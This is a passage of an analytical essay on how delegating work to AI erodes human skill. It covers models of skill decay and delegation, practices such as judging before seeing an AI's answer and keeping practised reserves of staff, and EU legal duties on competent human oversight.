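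Mathematicians don't have time to attempt every problem before reading its solution. Spending a month alone on each of OpenAI's 372 problems would take 31 years, while studying one solution a week would take a little over seven. Most mathematicians should therefore read the answers in most fields and save their unaided work for a few problems close to their own field. They should choose problems on which they have a real chance of making progress, even if they are unlikely to solve them. If an AI proof already exists, they can leave it unread until they have tried the problem themselves.

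Neither order works properly for the Riemann hypothesis yet, because there is no readable proof to study. People who spent years failing to prove the hypothesis probably have the best chance of extracting one from 17 million lines of code. They know where earlier attempts failed, so they know which part of the proof must contain something new.

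## When holding back pays: a model of skill and delegation

In standard decision theory, leaving an AI's proof unread looks like a mistake, because the mathematician is turning down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

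The theorem assumes that getting evidence has no downside, so it doesn't cover AI advice if asking for it leaves the person less able to decide later. If the theorem did cover such advice, nobody could defend holding back as a way to make better decisions.

### Good's theorem and its missing cost

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to release a change to a service. The change has a 70% chance of working. Releasing a working change gains 10 points, releasing a faulty one loses 20, and not releasing gains nothing. Without help, the engineer should release it, for an average gain of 1 point (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). Now suppose an AI can tell working changes from faulty ones 90% of the time. If the engineer releases the change only when the AI approves, the chance of releasing a working change is 63% and the chance of releasing a faulty one is 3%. The average gain rises to 5.7 points, so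 asking the AI is worth 4.7 points.

Good's proof covers every case of this kind. Write f(j, k) for the average value of taking action j when the answer is k, multiplied by the probability of that answer. Someone who asks first can pick the best action for each answer, and someone who doesn't ask has to pick one action for all of them. The theorem is that

sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

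The left side can't be smaller, because a person who asks can always ignore the answer and do what they would have done anyway. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best whatever the answer is.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the proof's assumptions, one of which is that getting the evidence doesn't change the situation or the actions available afterwards. He illustrates this with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but the check used it up. Asking an AI to find a fault has a milder version of the same problem, because the engineer learns what is wrong with the service but misses some practice at finding faults. Good attached a condition to his result, "provided that the cost is negligible".

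Another assumption is that people will use the evidence sensibly. If the engineer's AI were no better than a coin toss, a rational engineer would ignore it and still gain 1 on average, but one with automation bias would follow it and gain only 0.5. For the biased engineer, even advice with no effect on skill could be worth refusing.

Once asking reduces later performance, the engineer has to compare the 4.7 points gained today with the points lost later from missed practice. If skipping this diagnosis makes the next 50 decisions worse by an average of 0.1 points each, asking loses 5 points and the engineer should hold back. If it affects only the next 20, asking loses 2 points and the engineer should ask. Nobody could measure such a small effect from one question, so in practice the engineer has to choose habits about when to ask.

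The theorem is also a reason to ask the AI eventually. Once the engineer has written down a diagnosis, refusing to look at the AI's answer loses information for very little benefit.

### How output can rise and then fall

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model what habits of delegation do to a worker over time. The worker has skill S and hands a share u of the work to an AI, where u runs from 0 to 1. In simpler letters than theirs, the worker's output is

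(1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u

The first part is the work the person does alone, which depends entirely on their skill. The rest is the work done with AI. The number a is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and b is how much the user's skill adds to that. The number g is how much the benefit of delegating falls as people delegate more, perhaps because they start with the tasks that suit the AI best.

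Skill moves towards (1 − u)M at a rate set by k, where M is the highest level the worker could reach. Someone who always delegates a quarter of their work therefore ends up with three quarters of their maximum skill. This assumes that using AI never builds the skill, which Caosun and Aral acknowledge as a limitation. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are a counterexample, so the model fits people who hand work to the AI better than it fits people who study the AI's work.

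In an invented example, M = 1, a = 1.2, b = 0.4 and g = 0.4. A fully skilled worker without AI produces 1. If that worker hands everything to the AI, output rises to 1.2 at first, because the worker still has the skill to guide it fully. Over time the worker loses that skill and the 0.4 it added, and output settles at 0.8.

Output falls back to its original level when half the skill has gone. At Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of k = 0.3 a year, this takes about 2.3 years. It would take far less time at the rate Tatel and Ackerman estimated for accuracy. At either rate, a manager who checks after three months will find output above its original level.

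The manager might be right to accept the later loss. With k = 0.3, full delegation is better than none for anyone who discounts future output by more than 30% a year. Caosun and Aral show more generally that a person who foresees the whole decline can still choose to delegate, because the gains come first. Warning people about deskilling won't change their choice if they have already taken deskilling into account.

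Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, workers choose how much effort to put in, and skill grows with effort. More help from AI can reduce effort so much that output falls in the long run. They also find that output can fall without any loss of skill if the AI's successful answers get better but it fails as often as before, because workers then put less effort into covering for the failures.

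The result is different when the AI is much better. If a is 2 instead of 1.2 and the other numbers stay the same, full delegation raises output from 1 to 2 at first, and output settles at 1.6 once the skill is gone. The worker then depends completely on the AI but still produces 60% more than a skilled person without it. In general, full delegation beats working without AI in the long run whenever a − g is greater than M.

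Caosun and Aral suggest that data entry and routine letters are already like this, while customer-service scripting is closer to the first example. They sorted these jobs by judgement rather than measurement, and better AI will move more jobs into the same group as data entry. For such work, holding back has to be justified by something other than output.

### Adding a value for oversight

The model leaves out the ability to catch an AI's rare but serious mistakes. A simple way to include it is to add v × S to the worker's output, where v is the value of a fully skilled overseer. Caosun and Aral add a term of the same form, but they use it to represent not oversight but what skill is worth to the worker outside the job, for example in finding another employer or understanding things independently. The values of v below are also invented.

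With a = 2, a worker who never delegates is worth 1 + v in the long run, and one who delegates everything is worth 1.6. Never delegating is therefore better only if v is greater than 0.6. Suppose a skilled engineer working alone produces $200,000 of value a year. Their skill would have to prevent more than $120,000 of damage a year to justify working entirely without AI. Preventing five serious faults a year, each costing over $24,000, would be enough if nobody else would have caught them. Ordinary mistakes that the engineer corrects while working with the AI don't count towards v, because b already includes them.

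The required v rises as AI improves. If a rises to 3, v must exceed 1.6. The actual v could rise or fall. It stays the same if the AI makes a tenth as many serious errors but controls ten times as much money. For a mathematician who wants to understand a proof, v could stay high no matter how accurate the AI is, which is closer to how Caosun and Aral use the term.

In this example, having everyone do some of their work without AI is worse than either full practice or full delegation. The table uses v = 0.6, the value at which those two are equally good. Its last column uses a different assumption, explained below.

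| Share of work done without AI | Long-run output | Output plus 0.6 × S | Output plus 0.6 × √S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Partial delegation does badly because the worker keeps less skill and also uses it less. Someone who works alone half the time keeps half of their skill and uses it on half of their work, so the work they do alone yields a quarter of what an expert would produce by doing the whole job.

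This favours a practised reserve, meaning a few people who keep the full skill while everyone else delegates. In a team of ten, two people who never delegate and eight who always do produce 14.8. If all ten work without AI a fifth of the time, they produce 14.5. Both teams have the same total skill, but the second spreads it across ten people who can each do the job only badly. Keeping just one practised person in ten lowers the team's output by 0.6 out of a possible 16, or just under 4%. If that person can check everybody's work, the damage prevented across the whole team can be weighed against that loss.

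With M = 1, the all-or-nothing result holds only when b + g is less than 1. If the benefit of delegating falls off faster, with g = 0.8, and a is raised to 2.4 so that full delegation still settles at 1.6, a worker who splits the work evenly is worth 1.65, more than at either extreme. If some tasks suit AI much less than others, people should keep doing those themselves.

The best choice also depends on how useful a little skill is. The last column of the table replaces S with its square root, so that the first fifth of a person's skill provides about 45% of the oversight value. The best choice is then for everyone to practise a little, doing about 17% of their work without AI. With v at 0.3 instead of 0.6, that share falls to about 4%.

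The more realistic assumption depends on the task. A little training helps a navigator estimate a ship's position, but a sextant is no use until the navigator can complete the whole procedure. An organisation that faces both hidden and obvious failures probably needs a small reserve and a little practice for everyone else.

A reserve also needs people who stay in it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population whose members tend to copy whichever way of working seems to bring better results. When people switch frequently between working alone and using AI, they all end up with similar skills. When they rarely switch, the population can split into highly skilled people who work alone and others who depend on AI. Frigerio and colleagues treat this split as a danger of AI, but an organisation with a reserve would create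 it on purpose. A company that rotated its staff through the reserve every few weeks might never have anyone fully skilled.

### Is one day a week enough?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, favour having everyone do 20% of their tasks without AI, or about one day a week. They report that this "preserves 92% more capability" than having no such rule. Their model differs from Caosun and Aral's mainly in how people learn. Leaving out a small term that lets people relearn from almost nothing, and using S and u as before, skill changes at the rate

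L × S(1 − S)(1 − u) − F × S × u

where L is the speed of learning and F the speed of forgetting. People learn only on the work they do themselves, and they learn very slowly when they have little skill to build on.

At a fixed delegation share, this equation implies a minimum amount of practice. When S is close to zero, learning outpaces forgetting only if L(1 − u) is greater than Fu. The share of work done without AI must therefore exceed F/(L + F), or skill will fall almost to zero. Park and colleagues estimate L at 0.013 and F at 0.004 from school test results, which gives a minimum of 23.5%. Their simulations use 0.05 and 0.03, which raises it to 37.5%. Both minimums are higher than the 20% that one day of practice in a five-day week would provide.

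The 20% rule does somewhat better in their simulations, probably because the simulated AI can do only about 70% of tasks, so people get some practice anyway. Average skill ends up at 0.305 of the maximum, compared with 0.159 without the rule. That 92% increase is a large relative gain, but people still lose more than two thirds of their full skill. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level needed for resilience, and of the rules they tested, only 40% practice reached it.

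*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) offers a third equation for skill, which has no minimum amount of practice when the delegation share is fixed. The table compares the long-run skill each model implies, as a percentage of the maximum. The calculations include Park and colleagues' small relearning term and use Huang and Vishnoi's default decay rate.

| Model | 20% of work without AI | 50% of work without AI |
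|---|---|---|
| Caosun and Aral | 20% | 50% |
| Huang and Vishnoi | 11% | 33% |
| Park and colleagues, school estimates | 4% | 70% |
| Park and colleagues, simulation values | 1% | 41% |

None of the models supports the idea that one day of practice a week preserves most of a skill. Their estimates of how much it preserves vary widely because they use different equations. In Tatel's data, people who had occasional chances to perform a task lost accuracy more slowly, which suggests that small amounts of practice may preserve more skill than any of these models predict.

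The numbers behind Park and colleagues' version are also weak. To estimate forgetting in four fields, they took one before-and-after difference from each and chose F to reproduce it, so the curves were bound to fit. They treat the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate as pure loss of skill, although a change in the patients probably explains a good part of it. They treat the lower exam scores of students who used GPT-4 as forgetting, although those students had never learned the material. They also treat a 38% failure rate among pilots on a simulator test as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, although nobody had tested those pilots earlier.

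These four estimates also set L to 1 for convenience. Taken literally, they imply that pilots need to do only 0.2% of their work by hand and students 4.5%, far below 23.5%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from single points can't test the model.

The school estimates use more data, with 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the researchers had no measure of how much mathematics students handed to machines, so they used the share of the population with internet access, even though most teenagers who were online in 2010 were not getting a computer to do their homework. Two simpler models fitted the scores more closely but needed many more parameters. The estimate of L is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.038. With F held at 0.004, this interval implies a minimum amount of practice between about 10% and 33%.

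The model's predictions about the speed of learning cast more doubt on it. If L is 0.013 a year, someone who started with no skill and practised full time without AI would need about 350 years to reach half of the maximum. Children learn mathematics from nothing much faster than that. Park and colleagues' claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover depends on the same slow start, whereas the accountants who lost their knowledge of fixed assets were clearly improving within two years. Park and colleagues also put recovery at about 2,000 time steps in their simulations, but solving the equation with the values they give yields about 92.

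It is still plausible that some minimum amount of practice is needed to maintain a skill, since someone who practises too rarely may forget as much between sessions as they learn in each one. But the evidence doesn't show what the minimum is, or that it is the same for a pilot and a programmer. This model doesn't justify adopting 20%, or replacing it with 23.5%.

### Starting skill and tipping points

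So far the share of work people delegate has been fixed. In practice, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and then they lose skill, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

Huang and Vishnoi study this loop. In their model, a learner compares their own results with the AI's and adjusts how much they delegate. Depending on where they start, the learner ends up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation. For example, a learner might start with the same skill as the AI, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the default rate of decay, they reach full skill if they initially delegate less than a third of their work, and lose all their skill if they initially delegate more.

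Less skilled learners can lose their skill after a smaller amount of early delegation. Better AI also lowers the amount needed. If the AI's skill is 0.8, a starting delegation share of 11% or even less is enough for the learner at 0.5 to lose their skill. Caosun and Aral find a similar split for some tasks where the AI depends little on its user's skill. In one of their examples, workers who start below a third of their maximum skill lose all of it, while those who start above that keep improving.

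This is the best theoretical case for having beginners hold back more than experts, and it agrees with how Gukesh learned chess. But Huang and Vishnoi's result follows partly from their assumptions. They assume that a learner without AI always reaches the maximum skill eventually and that the AI's skill stays fixed below it, so working alone has to be better in the long run. These assumptions fit many tasks a few years ago, but in tasks where no human will ever match the AI, a learner who gives it up may never catch up with the AI's output.

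Their more useful result is that, as the AI's skill approaches the maximum, the range of starting points that lead to full skill shrinks to nothing. Someone who decides whether to delegate each task by asking if the AI would do it better will then delegate more and more until they have no skill left. If they delegate a fixed share of tasks instead, their skill in the model settles at the same long-run level wherever they started. People who want to keep a skill should therefore decide in advance how much to do alone, instead of judging case by case. The chess players who kept pressing the button would probably have benefited from such a rule.

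People can also lose less skill if they study the AI's output. In one variation of the model, if learners gain skill this way as fast as they forget, a learner who delegates everything settles at half the AI's skill instead of zero.

In simulations by Park and colleagues, average human skill falls sharply once the AI's ability relative to people passes a tipping point. Skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They measure this ability by dividing an AI's scores on four tests by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. Today's models would be at or near the top of the scale. If the measure and the model were both right, skills should be collapsing wherever people are free to delegate. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and test scores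 are a poor guide to how much of a real job people hand over.

Returning to unaided work may be harder than switching to AI. In a simplified version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, which ignores differences in skill between people who work alone and everyone else, most people keep working alone until the benefit of AI reaches 0.925, on a scale where the unaided work of a fully skilled person is worth 1. Then nearly everyone switches. They switch back only if the benefit falls to 0.325, because by then few of them can do well alone. In the full model, people who keep working alone stay more skilled than the rest, which weakens this effect. No study has yet observed such a tipping point in a real workplace, and the exact figures depend on assumed values. But the logic is sound, and it gives people a reason to start practising before they lose the skill.

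### When the model favours holding back

Each condition below corresponds to a quantity in one of the models. The examples use the invented numbers from above, with a = 2, g = 0.4 and v = 0.6 unless the table gives other values.

| Holding back pays more when | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill prevents serious damage that nothing else would prevent | High v | Full practice beats full delegation when v is above 0.6 |
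| The AI alone is little better than a skilled person, or worse | Low a − g | At 0.8, output alone justifies practice, but at 1.6 it does not |
| Work done with AI depends heavily on the user's skill | High b | Above 0.6, an even split beats both extremes |
| Relearning would take longer than the warning before a failure | Low k | At 0.3 a year, half the lost skill takes 2.3 years to return |
| People will need the skill for many years | Low discount rate | With a = 1.2, no delegation beats full delegation at rates below 30% a year |
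| The person is still learning and tends to rely on AI more over time | Low starting S | A learner as good as the AI tips at a third of the work |
| A little skill catches many of the errors | Value of S levels off | The best share without AI is about 17% for everyone |

The last condition mainly determines who should practise. If a little skill is nearly useless, keeping a small reserve of skilled people is better than having everyone practise a little.

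Relearning time matters even if today's experts never forget anything, because someone has to replace them. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become seniors only by practising on work that the AI doesn't cover, which shrinks every year. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until it runs short of seniors in 2032, but by 2050 it has lost 9%. The dates depend on rates that nobody has measured, but the delay is plausible for any skill that takes a decade to learn. For such a skill, a firm that waited for output to fall before training replacements would start a decade too late.

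In the models, an engineer gives up the same amount for every hour of practice, but a real engineer can choose when to practise. She may learn as much from a fault in a quiet test system as from one that has taken down the payment service, and she gives up far less by looking for it alone. Choosing such tasks reduces what she gives up without reducing the practice, so v doesn't have to be as high as 0.6 to justify holding back.

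## Ways of holding back, and who has to impose them

An engineer who plans to practise on a test system when work is quiet may never find the time. Most proposals for holding back therefore set rules for when people may see an AI's answer. Different rules make people practise different parts of a skill, and researchers have rarely tested whether people who follow them keep more of that skill.

### Judging before the AI does

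The mildest rule is the one suggested earlier for engineers and radiologists, who record their own answer before they see the AI's. They practise the whole judgement every time, but lose the time the AI would have saved. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), the oil company Shell requires its early-career staff only to frame a problem before using AI, so they practise just the first step of the work.

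Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter procedure, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers calculated how often pairs of people working this way would have been right, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. They did not test the procedure in a workplace. On all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference comes from cases where the AI contradicted the first person.

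| When the person and the AI disagreed | Right answer, one person with AI advice | Right answer, second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the gain in the first row outweighed the loss in the second, and separate judgements gave better answers on average. But they caught fewer of the AI's errors, which are the cases in the second row and the ones an overseer is there to catch. People with an opinion of their own usually kept it when the AI's advice was wrong, while the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. An organisation that mainly wants to catch errors would probably do better to show people the AI's answer after they have recorded their own.

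The procedure also takes more staff. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so 100 cases would need 122 to 149 human judgements. And it is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is far better than the people. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure is right about 89% of the time. People can avoid most of that loss by writing down their own judgement for practice and then following the AI unless they can point to a specific mistake.

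Berger and colleagues measured accuracy but did not track anyone's skill. Nobody seems to have spent a year comparing people who judge before seeing the AI's answers with people who see them from the start, and then tested both groups without AI.

### Alerts without answers

An AI can also tell people where to look without giving them the answer. A coding assistant might report that a file contains a fault and leave the engineer to find it. The chess players who improved most had alerts of this kind and no button for requesting the answer. The experiment shows that alerts are better than alerts plus answers on demand, but it had no randomised group that trained without alerts, so it doesn't show whether alerts are better than practising alone.

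One reason to withhold a model's answers is that people adopt wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the model's answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. They adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

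Alerts give engineers practice at diagnosing faults but not at noticing them. An engineer who gets an alert for every known fault may stop reading code that has no alerts, much as the students in Skitka's study missed events that their automated aid did not flag. This matters little to a learner who is trying to work out solutions, but an overseer needs to spend some time working without alerts.

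### Days and months without AI

No AI Fridays is a campaign that asks software teams to turn off their AI assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. It still allows AI tools that review code a person has written, because the person can learn from the comments. This exception is sensible because the help comes after the person has tried the work themselves. The only adopter listed on the campaign's website is htmx, a software project whose self-described CEO says they have made the day mandatory.

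The more AI helps, the more output people lose by giving it up for one day a week. Engineers who produce twice as much with AI would lose 10% of the week's output, and those who produce five times as much would lose 16%. This counts against the campaign's argument that a day a week should be easy to give up if AI makes people so much more productive. Engineers can reduce the loss by leaving difficult problems until Monday, but then they practise only on easy ones. A manager who wants the day to maintain debugging skill would have to save some suitable faults for it.

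No Sloptober (2026) challenged people to go without language-model tools for all of October 2026. The strict version covers home as well as work and rules out even AI summaries in search results. Participants can decide for themselves whether to use the tools for translation, and the challenge accepts that people whose employers insist on AI will have to bend the rules. Suggested activities include reviewing and cleaning up code that AI wrote earlier, which is close to what an overseer does.

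A month contains about as many working days as five months of Fridays, but people then have eleven months to forget what they practised. At the rate Tatel and Ackerman estimated, someone who stopped practising would lose half the accuracy gained in training well before the next October. The month is probably more useful as a test than as practice, because it is long enough for people to run into the less common parts of their job and discover which ones they can no longer do.

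Neither No AI Fridays nor No Sloptober has published measured outcomes. No Sloptober does suggest that teams record their speed, incidents and costs while using less AI. Those figures would show what teams give up by holding back. To find out which skills it preserves, a team would also have to test how well people work without AI, before holding back and some months after.

Larger companies are interested too. Partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend days without AI, which Lubnina (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, compares to school tests without calculators. Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles. Puzzles are unlikely to help an overseer much, because even training with confusing instrument readings, which is much closer to the job, did not prepare Casner's pilots for new failures. Lubnina points out that scientists have no convincing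 evidence that constant use of AI makes the brain deteriorate, but employers can still worry that their staff will lose a particular skill.

### Keeping AI from trainees

To prevent never-skilling, an organisation can withhold AI until a trainee has handled a minimum number of cases alone, or give access in stages. Singh and colleagues list both as methods institutions already use. The trainee practises every part of the job, including the routine parts an AI would take over first. But the work is slower and worse for months or years, and experienced staff have to supervise it.

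There is little evidence that banning AI for beginners produces better professionals than training them with it from the start. The study of six endoscopists suggested the opposite, and the economics students did not benefit from waiting ten minutes for their AI tutor. A ten-minute delay is weak evidence about a delay of a year, but Fischer and colleagues also found that the tutor helped most with students who knew least at the outset, the same people a ban for beginners would keep from using it.

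A better rule would restrict what the AI does for trainees but let them ask it for explanations. From the first week, it could comment on work they had finished, and it could give them full answers once they had passed a test without its help. Requiring a set number of cases is easier to administer than a test, but a trainee can get through fifty routine cases without meeting a difficult one.

### Simulators and unaided tests

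People can practise on old cases with known answers without putting anyone at risk. A radiologist can read scans from an archive, and an engineer can search a copy of a system for a fault that a colleague has planted. Only this arrangement provides regular practice with rare failures. Someone has to build the cases and keep changing them, because people soon learn them. The evidence that simulation works comes from medical training and does not cover the oversight of AI.

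An organisation can use the same cases to test people, but a short test is a much better guide to a team's skill than to one person's. Suppose a test contains 20 planted errors and the pass mark is 13. An overseer who catches 80% of errors will pass about 97% of the time, and one whose skill has faded to 60% will still pass about 42% of the time. If ten people had all faded that much, they would together catch around 120 of 200 errors instead of 160, and the decline would be easy to see.

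Ordinary performance figures are no substitute for measuring people's skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, some began saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study used interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud, so it recorded that staff felt they were losing skill but did not measure whether they were. Some pilots badly misjudged their own flying, so the staff may have lost more or less skill than they felt they had.

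Ehsan and colleagues worked with the staff on a framework for handling this, with early-warning signs, steps to contain the loss and routines for recovering the skill. They also added a feature to the planning software that let clinicians see who had made each earlier decision, and why. To keep it from being used for surveillance, they hid the records from managers, let people mask their names and kept the data out of performance reviews.

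Unaided tests need similar protection, because staff who expect to be punished for a low score will resist them, just as pilots avoid hand flying when they fear the monitoring data. But if managers never see the results, they cannot stop someone who has lost the skill from approving dangerous work. Managers could see the team's results, while each person gets their own score and time to practise before a second, longer test that counts.

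### A reserve who keep doing the work

Keeping some people in practice as a reserve preserves the full skill, including the ability to take over. In the previous section's invented example, keeping one such person in a team of ten reduced output by just under 4%.

The people in the reserve may also be worse off, because they will look slow beside colleagues who use AI. An employer that ranks everyone by output will drive them out, so it has to judge them instead by the errors they find or by how well they work when the AI is down.

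The remote specialists who guide Waymo's driverless cars resemble a reserve, but they do not keep doing the whole job. As Singh and colleagues describe the arrangement, a car calls a specialist when the road is ambiguous, so the specialist sees hard cases without the ordinary driving in between. This may be good practice for giving advice. Nobody seems to have measured how well a reserve keeps its skills in a workplace that otherwise runs on AI.

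### Why individuals can't do it alone

The chess players who kept pressing the button suggest that personal resolve is a weak basis for any of these arrangements. Even supervision did not stop everyone in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues. Staff made sure that students closed the tutor and the textbook before the test, but two of the 336 participants kept a window open in the background. No AI Fridays takes a similar view of temptation, comparing "a peek or two" to having a couple of drinks while trying to quit.

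Many workers also have no choice, because their employer requires them to use AI or sets targets they can't meet without it. The World Economic Forum article therefore argues that institutions should require practice without the system rather than rely on "good intention".

Rules about tools are easier to enforce than rules about thinking. Lubnina describes a "10-80-10" rule proposed by the entrepreneur Ryan Deiss, in which people do a little thinking first, AI does most of the work and people evaluate it at the end. She says companies don't yet know how to check that anyone follows it. A manager can see whether the AI assistant was turned on, or whether an engineer recorded a diagnosis before opening the AI's, but not whether the engineer thought hard about it.

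### When a trained worker can leave

Employers can require practice but may not want to pay for it. Suppose a year of regular practice costs a firm $20,000 in lost output and makes an engineer worth $30,000 more the following year. If the engineer has a 40% chance of leaving for another company, the firm expects to get back only $18,000, so it won't pay for the practice even though the practice is worth more than it costs.

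Singh and colleagues model this problem over two periods. A worker has skill s, and an AI produces α when it works, where α is greater than s. The firm chooses h, the share of the work it routes through the worker, from 0 to 1. When the AI works, output is

α + δh(s − α)

where δ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. Because s is below α, involving the worker lowers output. When the AI fails, the worker has to do the job alone and output is s. The firm therefore gives up output today to have a better fallback tomorrow.

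In the model, skill stays level when h, the share of the work the worker takes part in, equals γ/(φπ + γ). Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. With φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, as in one of the paper's examples, the worker has to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. As the AI gets more reliable, the firm needs the skill less often and has to give up more to keep it. The second effect depends on the assumption that people learn mainly from the AI's occasional failures, but an engineer can also practise by switching the AI off.

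If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most involvement to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages are lower. It trains them only to the level they need to take over when the AI fails. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect this choice, but the firm trains workers less if it expects failures to become rarer.

Mobility changes the firm's choice in two ways. A rival can hire the worker and benefit from the skill without having provided the training, which discourages firms from training. But workers also care about what a job will teach them, so a firm can attract them by offering more practice. When workers respond only weakly to such offers, the first effect dominates and firms provide less practice than a firm whose workers can't leave. When workers respond strongly, firms may compete to provide practice, and a more capable AI can then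 lead them to provide more of it. Two identical firms can also end up with different policies, with one training workers and the other relying on the shared pool of trained workers.

In the model, competition for workers can shift practice from beginners, who need it most, to people who are already good. Firms compete hardest for workers whose skill is just below the AI's, because extra skill raises those workers' market value most. If real employers behave this way, a tight labour market could give senior engineers days without AI while juniors never learn to work alone.

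These results are theoretical, and Singh and colleagues assume that everyone with the same skill earns the same wage at either firm, though they report that the main results hold when firms can also offer bonuses. A more serious limit is that everyone in the model knows when the AI has failed. A real overseer also has to catch errors that look like good work, and a firm that doesn't notice those errors will value the overseer even less than the model predicts.

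Workers could also pay for practice themselves. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that employees pay for training they could use in other jobs by accepting lower wages while they learn. Some engineers might take a pay cut for a job with regular unaided work, but few will do so just to protect the public from errors they would never have to pay for.

### Overseers as a shared resource

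Even a firm whose staff never left would probably train them too little, because other people bear much of the damage from a missed error. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a year to keep a radiologist's skills in practice, and this prevents $300,000 of harm. If the hospital would have borne only $60,000 of that harm, through lawsuits and repeat treatment, it loses $40,000 by providing the practice. The problem is more extreme for an AI laboratory, since a failure of oversight could harm people who have never used its products. Its competitors would also use the AI on days when its own researchers did not.

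Governments depend on the same pool of people. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. If companies let these skills fade, regulators will have trouble finding anyone who can check what the companies tell them.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes the disadvantage of being the only one to comply. Aviation regulators already encourage hand flying across the industry, although their guidance does not bind airlines. Professional bodies could require tests taken without AI for a licence. The requirement would follow workers from one employer to the next, so no firm would lose its investment when somebody resigned.

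Institutions can share some of the cost. Ten hospitals can use one archive of difficult scans for little more than one hospital would spend on it, and laboratories could jointly pay for a group of overseers who keep doing research without AI. But people who all practise on the same cases may come to miss the same things.

### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making competent oversight a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Separately, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

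Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since explaining the bias to Skitka's students prevented only some of their errors. A hospital could also appoint an excellent radiologist when it installs the software and still comply with the Act if she never practises unaided and her skill fades over the next ten years.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the law firm White & Case reports that an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the human oversight duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

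The same amendment weakened a broader duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough of it, but now they have to take measures to support its development. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That may be fair for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The change probably matters little for oversight, because knowing how AI systems go wrong does not give people the skills they need to check an AI's work, such as the ability to recognise a tumour.

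European data protection law comes closer to requiring skill. It restricts decisions made by machines alone, and the World Economic Forum article notes that regulators don't accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. The article argues that AI rules should go further and require a "demonstrated ability to override the system". A regulator could check that by planting errors for reviewers to catch and by testing reviewers without AI. This would be better than prescribing a number of hours of work without AI, since nobody knows how many hours are enough.

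### Waits imposed for safety

Some companies delay the use of their own AI for reasons unrelated to human skill. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development enough to steer it safely, but opposes a general pause. He calls the wait an experiment and a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

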